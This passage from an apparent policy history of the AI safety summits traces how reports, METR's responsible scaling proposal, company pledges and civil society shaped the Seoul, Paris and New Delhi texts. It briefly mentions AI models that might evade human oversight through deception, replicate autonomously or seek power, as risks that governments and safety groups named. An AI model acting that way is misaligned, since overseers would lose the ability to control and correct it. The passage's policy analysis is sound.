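Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and noted in a footnote that it no longer covers bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It still covers AI's effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own decisions. They also reported that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

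They gave two sensible reasons for the change. Evidence about frontier risks is the most uncertain, so a careful review is most useful there, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI could take up the broader questions. But they also cited the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on frontier risks, so the priorities governments set in 2023 helped justify leaving bias out of a report more than two years later.

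In his foreword, the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the report a different emphasis, writing that for India and the Global South, AI safety "is closely tied to inclusion". He listed concentration of power among the subjects covered, but the contents page shows no section on it, although it shows sections on jobs and autonomy.

### Objections to the authors and the framing

Some critics think the field has grown too close to the companies it studies. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported that technology experts and civil society groups at Seoul had welcomed more safety research but worried that "narrow corporate interests" dominated it. They wanted researchers to study how AI systems behave among real people and institutions, not just how models perform in tests. Companies review drafts of the report, but none of its 33 writers worked for a major AI developer, which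 is a fair answer to concerns about authorship. The complaint about method is harder to answer, because a report that summarises existing research will reflect whatever researchers have been funded to study.

Others object that the report takes speculative dangers too seriously. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence as "complete B.S." Bengio's best reply is the range of views among the colleagues he chose. The 2026 writers include Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and the senior advisers include his co-author Arvind Narayanan. Both are among the best-known sceptics of claims about AI's power. Marietje Schaake and Alondra Nelson, who put more weight on democracy and rights, are also advisers. The rules require the writers to say where experts disagree, and contributors do not have to endorse every sentence.

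The report is weaker on geographic representation. Apart from Concordia AI in Beijing, every institution listed beside a writer's name in 2026 is in Europe or North America. Reviewers, government nominees and senior advisers come from many more countries, including Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but they comment on drafts written elsewhere.

The United States has since stepped back from the report. Bengio said that American officials gave feedback on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to put their country's name to the final version, and the US is missing from the list of governments on the panel. Its absence doesn't weaken the report's evidence, but it does make the report harder to present as a shared view of the risks, because the US has most of the leading AI companies.

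The Seoul texts refer to the report cautiously. The leaders mention it only in an annex on safety science, not in their declaration, and say they intend to use such assessments to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Ministers "note" the interim edition but also "resolve to work together" on future ones. By the standard used for the other cases, the report is a mechanism because it has a chair, a budget, rules and a publication date. On the available evidence, no coalition can take credit for creating it, since a government commissioned it on a model borrowed from climate policy. Researchers influenced it afterwards, by filling it with their own account of the risks.

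### A nonprofit's idea for when to stop

The company pledges can be traced more clearly to a proposal for "responsible scaling policies", which the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team published in September 2023. The team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later became the independent organisation METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano, who ran the centre, with much of the thinking.

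Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards. It tests for those abilities as it builds bigger models. If a test finds one, the company must improve its safeguards before it goes further, and if it can't, it must stop.

METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would need to prevent any user from getting this help and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It should not release the model, even to its own staff, unless it could prevent this misuse. If it could not protect the weights, it should build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

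The proposal appealed to people who had disagreed about the pause letter. Those who expected disaster would get a pause when the evidence for it appeared, while those who thought the fears were overblown would expect the tests to find nothing and development to continue. Companies could also adopt it immediately and on their own.

METR warned that it expected voluntary commitments like those it had proposed to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It revised that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that the wording might give the opposite impression. It also suggested an exception under which a company whose less careful rivals were racing ahead might keep going, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

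Safety researchers disagreed about the proposal from the start. The topic page *Responsible Scaling Policies* on the AI Alignment Forum, where many of them debate, links to one essay that calls these policies "pauses done right" and another that calls them "Risk Management Done Wrong".

### From the proposal to the pledge

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, with four levels of safety precautions, according to AISafety.info. OpenAI released its version that December, and Google DeepMind released its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit.

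Meanwhile, the British government had taken up the idea. METR noted that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had already discussed responsible scaling in a speech. She asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before Bletchley, and they did so on 27 October 2023. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said that several firms were already putting the approach into practice. The same day, the government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a good policy might contain. The first of its nine items is "responsible capability scaling". Officials wrote that they had worked with research institutes, companies and civil society throughout, and that the guide was not government policy.

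Seven months later, companies pledged to do much of what the researchers had proposed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, and the table shows its key phrases beside those of the two earlier documents.

| | METR, September 2023 | UK government, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | "which specific observations about dangerous capabilities" would make scaling unsafe | "'risk thresholds' that limit the level of acceptable risk" | "thresholds at which severe risks", unless mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable" |
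| The safeguards | "what aspects of current protective measures are necessary" | "specific additional mitigations for systems at each risk threshold" | "how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" |
| Stopping | "pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved" | "preparations to pause development and/or deployment" | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
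| Outside scrutiny | "opportunities for third-party critique" | "external verification", such as independent audits | "how, if at all, external actors" take part |

The company pledges made in Seoul kept the structure of the researchers' proposals. Their wording on stopping is arguably firmer than that of the British guide, which asked companies only to prepare for a pause. The pledges are weaker on outside scrutiny. METR wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was keeping its promises, and the guide suggested independent audits. In Seoul the companies agreed only to explain what role outsiders have, so a company could comply by stating that they have none. Each company also sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate".

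The 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to follow a list of current good practices, such as testing models for weaknesses and labelling AI-generated content. Many leading companies had already agreed to most of these practices in July 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks. The other companies probably had more to do to meet the pledge, which was the first to include both a Chinese developer and two from the United Arab Emirates.

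METR's influence is easier to establish than that of any group at Bletchley. It published its proposal eight months before the pledge's text was final, and the pledge has the same parts in nearly the same order. In their statement, the ministers also warned of models capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", the exact phrase METR had used in 2023 for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The phrase is technical and rather awkward, so diplomats are unlikely to have come up with it independently. Officials could still have got it from a company or from Britain's AI Safety Institute.

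METR deserves only part of the credit. It developed the idea in consultation with "several parties", and Anthropic published its own policy the same month. Companies that already had such policies had good reason to want their competitors to accept similar limits. Most likely, METR supplied the design, a few companies showed that they could operate under it, and Britain presented it to the others.

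### What the companies did next

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, which suggests that the idea of publishing frameworks outlasted the summit. Some of the remaining signatories had published theirs earlier, so being missing from this count doesn't mean that a company broke its commitment.

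Companies also began to reach the limits they had set. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. METR had given a similar example two years earlier. Tech Policy Press noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, which signals that a model is approaching a limit.

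Governments don't enforce the pledge, so nonprofits have done most of the checking. METR and SaferAI both compare the companies' published policies. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a compulsory pause in 2023, now grades the companies on what they do voluntarily. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. It made a similar criticism of Google DeepMind, which wrote that it identified its critical capability levels through "ongoing analysis" but gave no details. Both companies had promised in Seoul to provide "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon", so by this account both had fallen short of that commitment.

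Trackers can only measure a company against what it has published, and there is no agreed standard for what it should publish. Experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about what companies should do when a model crosses a threshold, and about how much to rely on the computing power used in training, which outsiders can verify but companies can game. They widely agreed that computing power alone cannot show whether a system is too dangerous.

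Ministers in Seoul had planned to help settle such questions by working with companies, civil society and academics on thresholds for severe risk. They stated "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, which set a date but did not bind them to meet it. The UK government presented the plan as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

Their statement was also more explicit about loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration. Negotiators in 2023 had removed a line about AI systems seeking influence for themselves. In Seoul, ministers acknowledged that a model might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including through deception. Safety researchers had been raising this possibility for years, and the interim report had just set out the evidence for and against it.

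Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few governments had begun to turn some of these practices into law. METR, which invented the voluntary approach, had hoped for this in 2023, when it described company policies as a testbed for later regulation. The experts and civil society groups who called for mandatory commitments at Seoul were therefore asking for something METR also wanted.

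### How "inclusivity" got onto the agenda

In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024), the summit's host, told the other leaders that he wanted to widen the discussion of safety "to include AI innovation and inclusivity". The leaders then described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" in the Seoul Declaration.

The full texts of the leaders' and ministers' statements, in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), use inclusivity to cover many aims. Leaders wanted to narrow digital divides, promote linguistic and gender diversity, and protect human rights. They also promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance, a line that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* highlighted. Ministers went a little further and committed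 to promoting AI education and training. But they only "seek to" encourage developing countries to take part in decisions, and neither text creates a fund or body, or sets a deadline, for any of these aims.

In their statement, the ministers discussed workers mainly as people to retrain. They wanted AI to "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety" and welcomed efforts to make the workforce "confident users and developers of AI". They did not mention unions or collective bargaining, which critics of the Bletchley summit had wanted on the agenda.

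The leaders who promised to include others represented a small, wealthy group: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. Countries such as India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed only the ministers' statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had taken part at Bletchley, did not sign that statement.

### The Korean groups that were not invited

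On 20 May, the day before the summit, six South Korean organisations published a joint statement in Korean and English. They were the digital rights groups Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, committees of the lawyers' association Minbyun and of the arts group Cultural Action, and a campaign for free health care.

Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) welcomes both the discussion of AI's dangers and the General Assembly resolution of March 2024. But the six groups thought the organisers had undermined inclusion before the meeting began. They complained that organisations critical of the government's AI policies "were not even invited", and that the official website did not properly explain how the summit would work or who was taking part.

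They also disagreed with the government about what inclusion means. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had talked about sharing AI's benefits, closing gaps and respecting different cultures and languages. The groups replied that poorer countries and marginalised people should help govern AI, "not just as beneficiaries or consumers". They wanted an open forum where all countries could take part equally, instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries".

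People from academia and civil society did join company representatives at the ministers' session, according to Asia Business Daily. This is compatible with the groups' complaint that the government had left out its critics.

The declaration's language on inclusivity is much closer to Lee's version than to theirs, and Lee had set out his version before they published. With one day to go, they had no realistic chance of changing either text. They addressed their more practical demands to the National Assembly in Seoul. They pointed out that the ministry wanted to prevent deepfakes and other abuses, yet defended an AI bill with no penalties, arguing that too much regulation could hold back the industry. They asked legislators to write binding rules, and governments to agree on international ones so that companies could not escape national law.

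These groups could quote the leaders' promise of "active multi-stakeholder collaboration" at home, but it did not give them a role in South Korean policymaking either. In June 2025, Jinbonet, People's Solidarity and Minbyun joined two other organisations in criticising a new government for prioritising AI promotion, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025). Lee's former ministry led the drafting of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. A broader coalition of digital rights, environmental and women's groups, interviewed in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights*, said that civil society had been excluded from the drafting.

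## Paris, 2025: a wide consultation and a statement that safety groups rejected

France involved far more people in preparing its summit than Britain or South Korea had. More than 700 joined official working groups, and over 11,000 took part in a public consultation. Yet the statement that governments adopted in Paris in February 2025 imposed no new obligations on AI companies. Safety groups rejected it, and many of the groups whose concerns it included were also disappointed.

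### Who prepared the summit

President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, ran the preparations with five thematic envoys. Each thematic envoy coordinated a working group on one topic: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, or global governance. According to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, a steering committee met five times to set broad guidelines for these groups. Its members came from some 40 countries and international institutions, and from universities, companies and civil society. The working groups met regularly from the summer of 2024 to develop the summit's results. India co-chaired the summit and took part in all five working groups.

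Civil society's share varied from group to group. The trust group, which dealt with safety and security, had about 50 civil society organisations, more than 20 governments and around 30 companies. The group on work had almost 40 representatives, including the "international social partners", which usually means union and employer federations. Civil society held 10 of the 52 places in the governance group, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier.

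French officials also held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended. CAS Strategies' *Global Action Forum* describes a separate, invitation-only meeting where officials and civil society representatives from Global Majority countries drew up an agenda for Paris.

A place in a working group let organisations outside government propose projects and comment on other people's, but not negotiate the Statement. Creative Commons, a nonprofit that promotes open licences, spoke on an official panel about governance, but its *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025) acknowledged that such groups "may not hold the pen on drafting declarations".

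### What the public and the experts asked for

Five organisations ran the consultation in partnership with the summit: Make.org, a French online consultation platform; The Future Society; research centres at Sciences Po and the École normale supérieure; and the French Digital Council, which advises the government.

In the citizens' part of the consultation, 11,661 people submitted more than 570 proposals and cast about 120,000 votes on them. The participants came from around the world and chose to take part, so the votes don't measure public opinion in any particular country.

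The Future Society ran the expert part of the consultation. More than 200 contributors from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents helped produce 15 proposed "deliverables" that the summit could launch. One contributor was OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to inspect AI systems without exposing private data. In *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit*, it reported pressing for standard, verifiable evaluation methods.

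The participants wanted AI used where it had clearly shown its value and where people could manage the risks. They did not call for widespread deployment. Using AI for health care, climate action and the fight against disinformation had the broadest support.

### Ten recommendations and what became of them

The table compares the consultation's main recommendations with their closest matches in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) or among the projects that France and its partners launched alongside it.

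| Recommendation | Closest match | Level |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific cooperation on AI risks | Statement: governments reaffirm the UN scientific panel they had already agreed to create | Commitment, but an old one |
| A meaningful role for civil society and the Global South | Statement: "the need for inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" | Mention |
| A report card on companies' commitments | Statement: governments "note" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits | Absent |
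| Clear thresholds for oversight | None | Absent |
| Independent verification of AI systems | Statement: "audit" is one of many fields in which a new platform will support projects | Mention |
| A global initiative on AI education and critical thinking | Statement: governments want to anticipate effects on "training and education" | Mention |
| An international task force on disruption to jobs | Statement: a network of observatories to study AI and jobs | Mechanism, for research only |
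| A "GreenAI Leaderboard" | Side initiative: the AI Energy Score Leaderboard | Mechanism |
| Mandatory efficiency standards | Side initiative: a roadmap for developing standards, with no duty to meet them | Absent |
| AI for health, climate and other public purposes | Statement and side initiative: a public-interest platform with its own money | Mechanism |

The three mechanisms study, measure or fund something, while the three recommendations that disappeared would have given somebody grounds to tell a company it had fallen short. Ministers in Seoul had even aimed to propose risk thresholds by the Paris summit, but the Statement does not mention that aim.

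The consultation meets the first criterion in the test of influence because it finished before the summit and was an official part of the preparations. The leaderboard is a close match on the second criterion, and the observatories and the platform are reasonable matches.

The third question is whether the idea could have come from someone else, and that is harder to rule out. The working group on public-interest AI had been meeting since June 2024, and its envoy, Martin Tisné, wanted a global platform. French officials reported strong demand for one from developing countries. Even the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) recommended that France create an independent foundation with a fund for small, specialised models. The observatories were the work group's own project.

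The leaderboard's name and purpose are so similar to the experts' proposal that a connection is plausible, but its makers could have had the same idea independently. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025), a later report by The Future Society and the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, counts the leaderboard among the summit's achievements but does not credit the consultation for it. Most likely, the consultation gave French officials evidence of support for projects they already favoured but did not persuade them to adopt others.

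### The foundation, the coalition and the work pledge

The public-interest platform became Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million. It plans to widen access to good datasets, pay for open-source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects. The Statement names nine founding governments, five of them from the Global South: Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Philanthropic foundations also back Current AI, as do companies including Google and Salesforce.

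Rights groups liked the public interest AI foundation more than anything else announced in Paris, though they had reservations about who would control it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Computer Weekly that much would depend on the governance board and on whether the foundation could resist conflicting pressure from its funders. Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute pointed out that a "public" AI project may still rent computing power from private companies, and could get locked into contracts that leave it unclear who owns public data. Nobody had defined "public interest", and both Moorosi and Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, wanted a definition.

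The Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI was larger and looser. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 partners, including 37 technology companies. Only seven appear under "NGOs and associations", and one is AFNUM, a French industry association. Nvidia, IBM and Mistral AI joined, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which run many of the world's biggest data centres, are not on the list. Members agreed to talk and collaborate on projects, but not to limit their use of energy or water. The most concrete result in this area was an observatory on AI and energy at the International Energy Agency, which will collect data on what data centres consume.

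The third initiative was a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work. Companies that signed it made commitments on training, workers' privacy and digital skills. They also promised to protect "data enrichment" workers, who label and clean the data used in AI, often for low pay and in poorer countries. Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* reported that the organisation's own guidelines had informed the pledge. The claim is credible because Partnership on AI had a seat on the steering committee and had already published guidance on data enrichment work. It is an unusual example of civil society, because large technology companies founded it and many of its members are businesses. The pledge commits only the companies that signed it, and it does not give workers the right to bargain that unions had wanted.

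### Two changes after the text was final

EU governments unanimously approved the "final" Statement on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Negotiators then changed the paragraph on governance, which differs between the published text and the 7 February version in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

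In the earlier version of the statement, governments wrote, "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the published version, they only "take notes of" discussions in international forums. The mapping was the governance group's main task, and the ten civil society organisations in the group had spent seven months on it. Singh and Verdier explained that the group had based its review of existing initiatives on what each organisation declared about itself. The rapporteurs could not verify those declarations, so they decided to share the document only with members, the organisations concerned and the UN officials who might use it.

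Negotiators also attached a footnote to the phrase "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues", adding that these should be in line with the World Summit on the Information Society. That UN process on internet policy produced an agreement in 2005 that reserves authority over public policy to states and gives civil society a more modest role. The phrase was the closest the Statement came to promising participation, and the footnote may have narrowed it. Nobody has said publicly who asked for either change. Governments could evidently still edit the text when outsiders had no way to respond.

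### Who signed

The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Press reports of 60 or more signatories usually counted the EU and the Commission. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa all signed, making the group much more varied than the ten countries and the EU that backed the Seoul leaders' declaration.

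The version of the statement that names the founding members has a longer list of endorsers, which includes organisations as well as governments. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had published the critical communique after Bletchley, endorsed the Paris text. So did the European consumer organisation BEUC, Partnership on AI and the AI company Hugging Face. Civil society groups could thus endorse the wording, but only after states had settled it.

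### Why the United States and Britain refused

The American government did not explain its decision, according to the Law Gazette, but the Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* carried reports that it objected to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* also cited the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and diversity. Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest indication of the administration's thinking in his speech to the summit. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and wanted governments to put growth ahead of safety.

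Britain gave nearly opposite reasons for not signing. A government spokesperson said the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* quotes Downing Street as saying, "This isn't about the US." Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, gave the same explanation five months later and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

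Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly" in the Statement the government disagreed with. Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance suggested in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) that Britain probably feared losing American cooperation with its AI institute. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with the United States. RUSI, a British defence think tank, offered a more generous reading in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, suggesting that Britain might be defending what it had started at Bletchley.

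The official explanation fits the text, which is vague about governance and has a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI. But it doesn't explain why Britain could not sign a vague statement it mostly agreed with, when dozens of other governments signed it. Both motives may have played a part.

The Future of Life Institute had also urged countries not to sign, but the United States and Britain refused for other reasons. The United States thought the text asked for too much. Britain objected on national security in general and didn't mention loss of control or the institute's red lines. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, according to Computer Weekly, removed bias and freedom of expression from its work. Ministers had added bias to that body's remit about fifteen months earlier, on the eve of the Bletchley summit, and had credited their consultations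 for the addition.

### Why safety groups called it a step back

At Bletchley, governments had warned of "catastrophic" harm, and in Seoul, ministers had described models that might evade human oversight. The Paris Statement mentions neither. In it, governments "commend" the first two summits, "note" the voluntary commitments and promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only risk the text identifies. It does not mention frontier AI or the scientific report that Bengio's team had published at governments' request less than two weeks earlier.

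CSIS observed that AI had become far more capable since Bletchley, while leaders had stopped discussing what might go wrong. It reported "extreme disappointment" among civil society groups that had been enthusiastic in 2023. The Future of Life Institute considered the Paris statement too vague and unambitious to be worth signing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* credited Bletchley with being unique in taking seriously the possibility that the leading companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence.

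The Future of Life Institute's requests show how much safety groups had hoped for. It wanted France to set red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, helps develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. It also wanted leading companies to accept independent verification. Its other requests were a session where independent experts would discuss loss of control, a live demonstration of a dangerous capability, and a joint test of one advanced model by two countries' safety institutes, which would present their results.

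The institute sent interim recommendations to the French in November, but its final document is dated 6 February, two days after the "final" Statement went to EU governments. None of the red lines entered the Statement. The institute did better with requests that had little to do with severe risk. France launched a public-interest foundation, China took part and signed the Statement, and Macron announced the next host, although he chose India rather than Singapore, which the institute had suggested.

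Many companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, which supporters of the French approach could cite as evidence that safety work was continuing in other ways. None presented its framework at the summit, CSIS noted, and several launched products there.

### Gains in the agenda, and what they were worth

The Paris statement contained more of the equity groups' language than earlier summit texts. Governments included avoiding "market concentration" in one of their six priorities, whereas the Bletchley chair's summary had covered the subject in half a sentence. They also named gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection, and referred to "working conditions and social dialogue". Social dialogue usually means talks between unions, employers and governments. Though only a mention, this was closer to the unions' concerns than the Seoul ministers' plans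 for retraining.

Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the Paris statement's line on information integrity, a concern it said was missing from the Seoul Declaration. The press freedom group also listed omissions, including liability for developers and payment for media whose work developers use. UKTN (2025) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute also criticised the statement, saying it had no tools to hold companies "accountable for harms".

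Environmental campaigners had perhaps the strongest claim to progress. Governments recorded that they had discussed AI's energy use "at a Summit for the first time". *AI Action Summit in Paris*, by AlgorithmWatch directors Müller and Spielkamp, agreed that the sustainability of AI had reached international politics and was "there to stay". It also welcomed Current AI.

But they refused to join France's coalition, which they regarded as window-dressing because its founding document stressed that nothing in it was binding. They joined a rival alliance of more than 100 civil society organisations instead. They objected more strongly to the idea that countries needed ever larger models and data centres, and could stop worrying about the consequences if the electricity was nuclear. They thought the summit should have offered an alternative to Silicon Valley's approach, which they believed Europe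 had set out to copy.

Access Now's *AI Action Summit* argued that the Paris statement fell below a standard governments had already accepted. It said that UN General Assembly resolutions had ruled out AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, whereas the statement merely called AI "human rights based". It considered the text well meant but "devoid of tangible action due to current geopolitics".

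### Inside the Grand Palais and around it

The main event had room for more than 1,000 participants, roughly seven times as many as Bletchley. Complaints about access continued, but most now concerned who got to speak. Before the summit opened, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, noted that industry speakers clearly outnumbered those from civil society. It also found no panel on discrimination or sustainability in the main programme. The French environment ministry held a forum on sustainable AI with 200 participants, but as a side event.

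Access Now attended, along with some of its partners, mainly from the EU. It objected that few civil society organisations, especially from the Global Majority, had received invitations, and that companies dominated the platform. Creative Commons, by contrast, heard from fellow groups that the tone was markedly different from the earlier summits, with "a welcome diversity of civil society voices" on panels and in workshops. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which had been at Bletchley, thought the French had done "a good job of broadening the tent".

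Much of civil society's activity took place at side events. CSIS counted about 100 of them over about ten days and thought that everyone except industry and investors seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Griffin found people at these events more willing to express anger about market concentration than at any other big AI gathering she knew. Some events focused on loss of control, and Bengio spoke at many of them.

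Nearly 300 researchers and activists attended a symposium on public participation in AI at Sciences Po, according to Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) in *Civil Society*. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro, whose institutions had helped run the consultation, compared civil society's position to that of the commoners in France's Estates General of 1789. The commoners represented at least 97% of the population, but the clergy and nobility could outvote them. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* announced a plan, developed with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, to bring more than 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries into continuing deliberations. The first trial involved 70 students.

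### What pushed safety aside

On a quick reading, equity displaced safety in the Statement. The first of its six priorities is reducing digital divides, and none is about severe harm. The Future of Life Institute had apparently expected the two goals to compete. It recommended that future summits have two tracks, one on general-purpose AI for the countries and companies able to build it, and another on wider public benefits.

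Equity does not seem to have won out over safety, because the consultation's proposals for mandatory efficiency standards failed along with those for safety thresholds. The groups themselves did not divide neatly between the two causes either. At an official side event on 11 February, 61 participants proposed priorities for AI governance, and Jeanmaire and colleagues then asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten of them. Legally binding red lines came first, averaging 7.25 points out of 10, and independent audits came second. Sustainability, equity and labour protections, combined in one item, came ninth, and more summits came last. The sample was small and anonymous, and an organisation that works on AI risk helped to run the survey, so the exact order is not reliable. But the top choice covered systems that were "high-risk or uncontrollable" and incompatible with human rights, a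 description that people from both camps could support.

France's industrial aims explain the outcome better. In the press kit, officials asked how countries could "massively develop" AI and its uses, although participants in their own consultation had preferred targeted use. The summit ended with a Business Day for investors and start-ups. Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in France. Current AI's $400 million was less than half of one percent of that. He promoted French nuclear power with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", and he and EU leaders promised to simplify regulation. According to Müller and Spielkamp, Vance liked the "deregulatory flavor". Schoemaker reported in *Where Are All The People?* that many observers saw the summit as closer to a trade fair.

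Several equity themes were compatible with this programme. Open models suited Mistral AI and Hugging Face, low-carbon computing suited France's large nuclear fleet, and a platform for public-interest AI promised some independence from American companies. France could promote all of these without restricting anyone. Warnings about catastrophic risk had no such use to a host looking for investors, which is probably why the statement dropped the language of safety along with its enforcement, but for equity dropped mainly the enforcement.

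American politics may have weakened the text further. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January, during the drafting, and a host that wanted his government's signature had a reason to cut anything that might offend it. That would fit Hersey's report of 4 February that the drafts were growing less ambitious on human rights and job protections, though nobody has shown that American pressure caused this. Trump's return can't explain the change of theme, because the five working groups had been meeting since the previous summer, months before he was elected.

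## New Delhi, 2026: the first summit in the Global South

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It opened the summit to the public, invited civil society to run official events, and persuaded the United States and China to sign the declaration. Campaigners from Africa, Asia and Latin America had more opportunity to participate than at any earlier summit, but the declaration contains less of what they wanted than the Paris statement did.

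### Three themes and seven working groups

The Indian government organised the summit around three "sutras", or guiding principles: people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, called "chakras", covered skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, energy efficiency and resilience, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, explains that earlier hosts had asked how to develop the most capable models safely, while India wanted to discuss how to get AI into farming, health care, education and public services.

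The theme also had political uses. The AI Now Institute, which had sent its director to Bletchley, thought India wanted to lead a "third way" between the American and Chinese approaches while still relying on American companies for much of its infrastructure. Apar Gupta, who founded the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, looked at the domestic audience in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). He argued that the Sanskrit vocabulary suited the ruling party's Hindu majoritarian politics and that the event was meant to present Prime Minister Narendra Modi as a global leader.

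More than 100 countries took part in the working groups, according to *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the group on safe and trusted AI with a co-chair from Japan. Civil society organisations had held places in the working groups in Paris, but in India they seem to have taken part mainly through consultations and events. IT for Change, an Indian NGO, joined three consultations that the chairs ran, on skills, energy efficiency and AI resources.

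The safety group met behind closed doors on 11 December 2025, as the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced. CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* lists a provisional panel for the public part of the programme in Chennai, with Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, and speakers from Microsoft, Anthropic and the Indian technology company Wipro. So two months before the summit, at least two Indian research groups had a chance to talk to the people working on its safety theme.

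### What groups did beforehand

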